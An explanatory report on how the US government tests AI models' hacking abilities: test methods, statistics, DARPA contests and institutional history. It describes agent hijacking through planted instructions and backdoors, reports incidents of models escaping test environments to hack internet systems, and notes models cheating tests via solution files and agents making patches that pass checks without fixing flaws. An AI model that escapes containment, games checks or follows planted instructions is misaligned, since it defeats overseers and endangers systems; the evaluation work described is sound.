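# US federal capacity to test and study AI cyber threats: its development and its limits

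## What a federal test of AI hacking ability involves and who runs it

The United States government tests how well artificial intelligence (AI) models can hack, meaning find flaws in software and use them to enter computers without permission. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held contests in automated hacking in the 2010s, but the government has had a civilian office for testing general-purpose AI models only since 2023. That office, the Center for short, is in the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice. It leads the unclassified tests, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, does similar work in secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models have passed a classified threshold of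 hacking ability.

The Center mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and does so before their public release when it can. This early testing matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and no one can recall them once they are released.

A test usually produces a score, such as 40 tasks solved out of 100. The score depends not only on the model but also on which tasks the testers chose, what tools they gave the model and how much computing time they paid for. Changing any of these can change the score a lot.

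### Three threats

People use the phrase "AI cyber threat" for three things. The first is misuse, in which a person, such as a criminal or a foreign intelligence officer, uses a model to attack somebody else's computers. The second is an attack on an AI system itself. Many models now work as agents, meaning that software connects the model to tools such as a web browser and lets it act in a loop until it finishes a job. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, or tamper with a model's training to give it a hidden backdoor. The third is unprompted intrusion, in which an agent breaks into a system even though nobody instructed it to or hijacked it.

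The Center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In January 2026, the Center sought public advice on AI agents through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the request covered hijacking and backdoors, as well as "uncompromised models" that may "pursue misaligned objectives". By August, there were real cases of this last risk. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) mentions incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models left their isolated test environments and hacked into systems on the internet.

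NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI divides the subject differently. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, it distinguishes securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against adversarial uses of AI. These categories suit an organisation planning its defences, but there is no separate one for AI agents that break into systems without being instructed to.

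Testers need different evidence for each of these threats. For misuse, they measure what a model can do when told to attack. For attacks on AI systems, they try to hijack the agent themselves. For unprompted intrusion, they need a propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way without being asked. Ability tests are somewhat relevant to unprompted intrusion, since a model that cannot hack will not do so unprompted, but a high score does not show whether a model is inclined to hack. Most of the tests described below measure ability.

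### The kinds of test, from least to most realistic

The most basic test is a set of questions, which the model answers without hacking anything. Testers might ask which of four commands would expose a given flaw, for instance, and a program marks the answers. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat on many models. In January 2026 the Center published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automatically marked tests in general. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, these tests suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective.

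The main difficulty with question sets is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. NIST gives the example of people who claim that a system has "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering math problems. The gap is surely wider in hacking, since a student may know every textbook answer about software flaws without ever having broken into a system. Contamination is another risk, because a model that saw the questions in its training data may score well from memory. A poor result on a question set is therefore some evidence that a model lacks the basics, but a good result is only weak evidence that it can hack.

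Capture-the-flag tasks require actual hacking. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable program or machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Marking is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. But each task is a puzzle built to have a solution, so success shows that the model has a particular skill, not that it could choose a target, find the one way in among many dead ends and avoid notice.

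These tasks are also becoming too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has run joint tests with the Center, has a suite of narrow hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a human 12 hours. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and their number is a rough measure of computing effort.) Once a model solves almost every task, testers call the benchmark saturated, because it gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

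A model can also retrieve a flag without doing the hacking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that models may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and reading the records of what the model did. The network's members are nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union.

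In tests of exploit development, the model works on more ordinary software. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses a flaw to do something the owner did not allow. Testers can give the model the program's source code (a "white box" test) or withhold it (a "black box" test), which is closer to the situation most attackers face. Johnson describes such tests by the security company XBOW. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%, and GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than its predecessor did with it. XBOW also found that Mythos Preview was excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. Testers who count the flaws a model finds could therefore rank the same models differently from testers who require working exploits.

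An exploit is normally one step of an attack. To see whether a model can put the steps together, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network where they can safely try whole attacks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. Performance rose by about the same amount with each doubling of computing effort, and the researchers saw no plateau.

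A range is the closest a tester can lawfully and safely get to watching a real attack. But it contains only the alarms, watchful staff and forgotten old machines that its builders put there, so a range test alone cannot show whether a model would do better or worse on a real network. A model that takes over a quiet simulated network might do worse against a company whose security team responds, or better against one whose network is badly maintained.

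Uplift studies differ from the other four methods because their subjects are people. One group attempts a harmful or difficult task with the model's help, another attempts it with ordinary means such as an internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Of the five methods, only this one directly measures how much a model adds to what a human attacker could already do. It is slow because testers have to recruit people, train them and wait for them to finish. The result also depends on whom they recruit, since help that transforms a novice's work may make little difference to a professional's. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats these studies as randomised controlled trials, like those in medicine, and examines their methodological problems.

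The government has not settled its own method for measuring uplift. On 24 November 2026 the Center published a first draft of guidance, numbered NIST SP 2400-801, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now uses in place of "AI".) Besides harm, the Center's uplift studies cover how far AI raises productivity across a range of tasks, according to NIST's list of the Center's work.

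### Elicitation, and why testers want models without safeguards

A model's first answer to a plainly worded request is a poor guide to what it can do, so testers try to get its best performance by giving it better instructions, suitable tools, repeated attempts and more computing time. They call this elicitation. If they do too little of it, they may report that a model lacks an ability that a patient attacker later discovers.

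Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they keep adjusting the instructions until it passes a particular set of tasks, because the instructions are then fitted to those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Testers explore by hand on perhaps two to five tasks, tune their instructions and settings on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the final, reported run. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks in each set is usually what matters.

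Computing effort is the part of elicitation that has changed most with recent models. Long tasks consume more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first, and a failure may mean only that the budget was too small. No model completed UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, in the institute's wider results, models solved about 8% of hacking tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. UK AISI and the security firm Irregular had already argued for large budgets in the institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

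Safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester records a failure that looks the same as inability. But an attacker may find wording that gets around the refusal, steal the model, or retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. A prudent tester therefore measures separately what the model can do with the safeguards off and how much effort it takes to defeat them when they are on. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the Center versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Since they may not always do so, readers of any federal result need to know which version was tested.

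### Two calculations

Suppose that a model solves a certain task in 10% of independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9, so ten attempts in a row all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is therefore about 65%. In general it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and k is the number of attempts. Testers call this measure pass@k. With thirty attempts the same model reaches 96%. Nothing about the model has changed, but a tester who can afford one attempt will probably report that it cannot do the task, and a tester who can afford thirty will almost certainly report that it can.

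The relevant figure depends on the attacker. The 96% applies to someone who works on a private copy of the software and can fail repeatedly at no risk, while the 10% applies to someone who has a single chance before an alarm goes off.

The same arithmetic explains why cheap models worry some researchers. If a large model solves the task 40% of the time but costs ten times as much per attempt as the small one, the price of one attempt by the large model buys ten by the small model, which then has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that cheaper models given more time "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". More attempts help only if each has some chance of success, and Ziegler added that the approach did not work six months earlier because such models got lost on long tasks.

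For that reason, the formula does not work for an average over many tasks. A model that averages 10% might solve each task one time in ten, or it might solve a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never. In the second case, ten attempts at each task would leave its score at 10%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), the Center's guidance on statistics, describes how to tell such cases apart with a generalized linear mixed model. This method estimates how difficult each question is and how able each AI model is, and it separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

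They tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks, none of them about hacking. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, gives an example of why the method is useful. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two problem sets, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were fairly consistent when they repeated the same table question, but their results varied more when they repeated a logic question. By the formula above, extra attempts would probably raise the logic score more, despite the similar averages.

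The other calculation is the margin of error, which depends on the number of tasks. If a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks, each scored as one or zero, the standard deviation of the results is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Dividing this by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error, which is 0.49 ÷ 10, or 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9.6 points, so the result should be reported as "40, give or take about 10". A second model that solves 48 out of 100 similar tasks has not clearly done better. To halve the margin, a tester needs four times as many tasks.

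Careful elicitation increases the margin of error because it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. If a tester sets aside 75 of the hundred tasks for tuning, 25 remain, and at a success rate of 40% the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way.

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly these tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of tasks like them. The simple margin of 10 points is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's tasks are fixed and their selection adds no uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in general. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the one that matters for security, because real attacks won't consist of the tester's hundred tasks.

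### The federal bodies

The Center began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main government contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may endanger national security, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, especially Chinese ones.

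Other bodies hold much of the government's expertise in hacking:

- The NSA brings knowledge of real attacks and secret methods, and sets the classified threshold mentioned above.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and other essential services to defend their networks, so it has to turn test results into warnings and repairs.
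- DARPA pays for research that is too speculative for other agencies, including research on software that finds and fixes flaws by itself.
- The Energy Department's national laboratories contribute supercomputers, scientists and long experience of classified work.
- Federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are non-profit bodies that do technical work mainly for a sponsoring agency.

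To bring these together, the Center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who give feedback on evaluations. Officials from other agencies may also take part in the evaluations.

### What capacity consists of

The government needs five things to test a given model, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another.

A federal test needs people who can build a cyber range, elicit a model's best work and notice when it has cheated. Such people are scarce, and the companies want them too. The Center has few of them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it in November as a "tiny" division without a permanent leader.

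Testing requires computing power, test environments, and access to models without safeguards, early enough for the results to be useful. If models achieve nothing on a test range with fewer than 30 million tokens per attempt, and a reliable estimate requires many attempts on many tasks, an agency with a small computing budget will systematically underrate the models it tests, however good its staff.

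The fourth requirement is cleared facilities, which are buildings and networks approved for secret information and staffed by people with security clearances. Without them, testers cannot use the NSA's knowledge of unpublished flaws or try a model on tasks that would be dangerous to publish. The Center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments.

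The last element is legal authority, the power to require a test or to act on its result. The Center can download an open-weight model and test it without asking its maker. But a closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the Center's agreements with developers are voluntary, so the government needs companies' consent to test the most capable American models.

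## DARPA's contests in automated hacking and repair, 2014 to 2025

The federal government paid for research on automated hacking years before language models were useful for it. DARPA ran two prize contests, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025). Outside teams entered cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA set the problem and paid the teams that solved it best, so it did not have to employ its own specialists to build these systems.

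### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA wanted its automated hacking contest to do for computer security what its driving contest had done for self-driving vehicles, according to Brumley (2018), who led the winning team. More than 100 teams registered. After a year DARPA cut them to seven, whose machines competed in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 in a final that lasted more than eight hours.

Each machine received the same unfamiliar programs as binaries, the machine code a computer runs, without the source code programmers write. It had to find flaws in them, write exploits that worked against its opponents' copies, and patch its own copies before an opponent broke them. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the later contest, mentions two of the techniques used, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic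 execution works out mathematically which inputs would send the program down a given path. The organisers used custom programs on a simplified operating system, so success did not show that a machine could cope with ordinary software.

DARPA did not make the scoring rules for the final easy to find, so the security analyst fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, pieced them together from its documents. For each program in each round, a machine's score was

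availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the machine's copy of the program still worked properly. Security ran from 1 to 2 and was highest if no opponent exploited that copy. Evaluation also ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of opponents the machine successfully exploited. A perfect machine therefore got 400 points. A machine that did nothing got 200, or 100 if some opponent had a working exploit.

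This made repair risky. A machine that fixed a flaw but damaged the program, cutting availability to 0.4, scored 0.4 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 80 points if it had no exploit of its own. It would have scored 100 by leaving the flaw alone.

ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, won with its machine, Mayhem. Mayhem scored 270,042 points and won $2 million, Communications of the ACM reported. By fuzyll's calculation, that was less than half of the possible 568,800 points. Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds because it took too long to receive data. In each round from 71 to 94, its score exactly matched fuzyll's calculation for an idle machine.

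An idle machine would have come third over the whole game, with 258,500 points. Mechanical Phish, which won $750,000 for third place, scored 254,452, although Shellphish, the team that built it, wrote that it made more successful exploits than any other machine. The calculation may overstate the idle machine's score, because any exploits that arrived after every opponent had patched would have scored nothing but could have worked on a machine that never patched. Fuzyll did not check whether this happened, but still thought the game was well designed and blamed the result on the difficulty of the problem. The machines could find flaws, but they often lost as much through clumsy repairs as they gained.

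ForAllSecure then entered Mayhem against human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where it finished last of 15. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had expected this. In ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, members of the team blamed both technical problems and the type of task. The machines' contest had roughly 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while the human contest had perhaps a dozen.

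### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA launched its next contest of this kind in 2023, and ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research, joined in 2024. Teams now had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software instead of attacking each other. They had access to the source code and could use commercial language models.

The organisers planted flaws in copies of projects such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration, so that the flaws would not already be in the AI models' training data.

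Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the contest, reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models in the final. Its authors include members of three finalist teams, among them the winner, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the contractor that organised the contest. The teams' systems could use the internet only to reach the approved models and to get what they needed to build their software. About 94% of the model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the contest depended heavily on companies whose products the government now wants to test.

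The scoring rewarded work that would save a software developer's time:

- A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch that removed the flaw and left the program working earned up to 6.
- A correct judgement on whether an automated security alert was genuine earned up to 1.
- A "bundle" that linked the proof, patch or alert for one flaw earned up to 7, but a wrong link could cost as much.

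Proofs, patches and judgements lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. DARPA also cut a team's total on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues put the reduction at 6% for a team that was right half the time and 13% for one that was right 40% of the time. Those figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. Under that formula, a team that was right 20% of the time would lose 41% of its points.

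### The results of 2024 and 2025

At the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers ran nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel. The top seven teams each received $2 million and advanced to the final (DARPA, 2024). In the final a year later, their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The results below are from the semifinal announcement and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

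| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA at first said the final had 70 planted flaws, which is why some accounts give 77% and 61%. The percentages combine all the teams' results, and any single system did worse.

The improvement from semifinal to final is hard to interpret because both the systems and the contest changed. For the final, DARPA dropped the semifinal rule that a team had to prove a flaw before its patch could count. That rule had held back systems that were better at patching than at finding flaws. The final also used different projects, and the finalists had another year to work.

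Not every success needed AI. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, and found 34 of the 63 flaws planted in the final. But the teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit language models with most of that advantage. In 15 of the 22 cases, the teams' systems had information on which code had recently changed and could concentrate on it. The models also helped construct inputs in complicated formats, such as a valid spreadsheet, which random changes to a file rarely produce.

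DARPA's best-known figure is the cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on an alert or a bundle, and puts total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. There were far fewer flaws than that, so most of the successes must have been repeats. (One team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.)

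DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is unfair because a company normally pays a bounty only once for each new flaw. The teams found 72 different flaws, planted and real, which works out at about $5,000 each. An ordinary user would pay less than that, because they would not hire seven teams to search the same code. The realistic price was probably between $152 and $5,000, and neither figure includes the teams' salaries.

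Counts of the real flaws differ by source and date. DARPA reported 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later gave 25, with 12 patched. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers eventually reproduced 27 issues, some of which did not matter for security. The Apache POI project, for example, tells its users to expect any type of error when it processes a document, so it does not treat an input that causes one as a security flaw.

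### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, came first with 392.8 points and won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4 points, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, came third with 210.7. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many independent methods side by side, including eight different patching agents, so that one could succeed where another failed.

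Zhang and colleagues, however, attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once their systems had compiled it. Theori also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, more than the 8.7 points that separated it from second place. As with Mayhem in 2016, the final scores depended on whether a system kept running as well as whether it could find flaws, so they are a poor guide to how good the underlying language models were at hacking.

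Automatic checks can also pass patches that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, along with proofs that they existed. Its patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human experts judged the patches for 20 of those flaws to be wrong. For instance, agents sometimes stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without correcting the mistake that caused it. The better finalists were more accurate, and about 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct. A tester who relies on automatic checks alone will probably overstate how well an AI system repairs software.

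These scores are out of date because the systems used models from mid-2025, and the models of 2026 are much better at hacking.

### What a contest leaves behind

A prize lets an agency draw on expertise without knowing in advance who has it. DARPA offered $29.5 million over the two years of the AI Cyber Challenge and got the work of 42 entrants, most of whom won nothing. The winners also committed substantial resources. Taesoo Kim, the leader of Team Atlanta, said in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that his team used more than 100 billion tokens on one OpenAI model alone.

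Contests also keep specialists in the field. Shellphish reached both finals, and Tyler Nighswander of Theori had been on the winning team in 2016. DARPA released data from both contests for outsiders to study, and the analyses by fuzyll and by Zhang and colleagues depended on it. However, the organisers designed the 2025 records for live monitoring and scoring, so they often do not show why a system failed.

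DARPA required all seven finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, but more than half a year later Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis, for example, needed over 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Some teams had made simpler versions, including one from Trail of Bits that runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues built a common framework that runs such systems locally, moved Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, in eight projects.

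The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has since taken over the framework, and several teams have kept looking for flaws. By Woeste's count, the FuzzingBrain team has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects. DARPA and ARPA-H encouraged this work by offering another $1.4 million for fixing software that matters to critical infrastructure, in steps of $10,000 and up to $200,000 a team.

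Much of the expertise went to companies. Kim and several teammates joined Microsoft, where they used the lessons of the contest to build a system for finding flaws, codenamed MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH to turn thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This is arguably what DARPA wanted, since it had set out to get the technology into wide use, but it also means the government has to hire back the skills it paid to develop. In September 2026, Theori's subsidiary Xint announced that DARPA had chosen it to examine messaging apps used in the military, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

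Neither contest created a permanent federal staff who can test an unreleased model at short notice. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years, and its teams knew the rules and the available models well enough to build their systems around them. They also practised in three unscored rounds before the final. If a developer offers the government a new model a few weeks before release, there is no time to run a contest. Government employees must already have the test tasks, the computers and permission to handle the model. They would also need different tests, because the AI Cyber Challenge measured how well systems found and repaired flaws in source code, and never required them to break into a network or avoid detection once inside.

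## The first civilian testing institute, 2023 and 2024

At the start of 2023 the federal government had no team whose job was to test language models. Nobody had seen much need for one, because ChatGPT had come out only in November 2022, earlier language models were of little use to a hacker, and DARPA had got its research on automated hacking from outside teams. NIST had the most relevant skills, but it mainly produces measurement methods and guidance for others to apply. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released that January, was voluntary. The companies held the models, and most did their own testing. No law gave a federal official the right to examine a model before its release.

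### Promises and a public contest

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised internal and external red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) on subjects that included hacking. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time that all of them had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, said the commitments would "help industry and government develop the capacities" to make AI safe, which suggests that the government did not yet have them.

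Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promise applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model already released. A new model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered, nor was one that was weaker than GPT-4 overall but better at hacking. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues.

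In August the White House backed a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, the conference where Mayhem had lost to human teams seven years earlier. The outside groups AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 users and 17,469 conversations, about eight per user, with an average of nine messages per conversation.

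The contest tested the safeguards of AI models by having people try to hack them, and had little to do with whether AI itself can hack. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes contestants looking for one-off prompts that would draw unwanted responses from several models. CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, and that building a red-teaming industry would not be easy. Like DARPA's contests, it produced useful data but no lasting federal team.

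The next month, on 28 September 2023, NSA director General Paul Nakasone announced a permanent body, the AI Security Center, within the agency's existing office for working with private industry and foreign partners (Associated Press, 2023, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*). The center would bring together the NSA's scattered work on AI security and develop evaluation methods for national security systems and defence contractors (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing".

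By that definition, the new body was mainly concerned with attacks on AI systems, including the theft of American models. Testing how well a model could attack other computers became an explicit task only a year later. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives the body's current name, but the agency still defines the body's subject in almost the same words.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

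President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). Broadly, this is a general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples is a model that enables powerful hacking operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so training a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests did not exempt it.

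The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Companies developing such models had to tell the government about:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training from attackers
- who held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them
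- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives

NIST was to write guidance on how to run red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the development of exploits and a model's ability to copy itself. This requirement did not give federal testers access to the models, and a company that had never tested for hacking had nothing to report on it.

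Commerce was supposed to decide which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, a data centre of that size would take 10⁶ seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰), or about 12 days, to reach the general threshold for a model. Training never runs at the theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it would take about a month.

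A threshold of this kind is easy to apply because a company knows how much computing it plans to use before training starts, whereas a model's hacking ability is unknown until it is tested. But the amount of computing is only an indirect measure of ability. A small model trained mainly on hacking could stay far below 10²⁶ operations and be more useful to an attacker than a large model that was mediocre at it.

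The order also gave NIST 270 days to start developing guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful AI abilities, such as those in hacking and biology. The Energy Department had the same period to plan its own tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical, biological and infrastructure threats, and to begin building them as far as its budget allowed. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

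### The institute inside NIST

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center was then called, in late 2023. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* traces the institute to the executive order and describes its task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. NIST is not a regulator, which probably made companies more willing to show it unreleased products but also meant the Center could not demand to see them.

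The Center's early output was guidance. In July 2024, at the order's 270-day deadline, the Commerce Department published the Center's first draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks, NIST reported.

Its British counterpart, UK AISI, moved faster. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from spring 2024, describes a technical team of more than 30 researchers who had already tested several publicly available models, including on hacking. The team had also published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which the Center later used in its own hacking tests.

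### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the Center announced memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and work with each company on research into measuring abilities and risks. The Center also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI.

Unlike the executive order, this gave the Center's staff a way to run their own tests on an unreleased model. But Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding", so a company could hand over a model late, or stop cooperating, without breaking the law. Nothing in the announcement set a minimum testing period, promised a version without safeguards or let the Center delay a release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced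 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Google, Meta and xAI, for example, had no such agreement at the time.

Still, a voluntary agreement could last. OpenAI later wrote that it had worked with the renamed Center for more than a year to evaluate its models' abilities in hacking and other areas.

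### The memorandum of October 2024

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that set out for the first time which agency should test what. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* reported that the memorandum formally designated the Center and strengthened its links with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy Departments. The White House divided the work as follows.

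| Body | Subject of its tests | Classified? | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous behaviour | No | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Hacking | Yes | Be able to test models quickly and systematically, within 120 days |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological risks | Both | Seek the same ability within 120 days, and complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 180 |

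The division of work mostly followed existing expertise. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already handles the secret data that a serious test of AI's nuclear risks would need. CISA had no tests to run, but was to help apply the Center's guidance to essential services.

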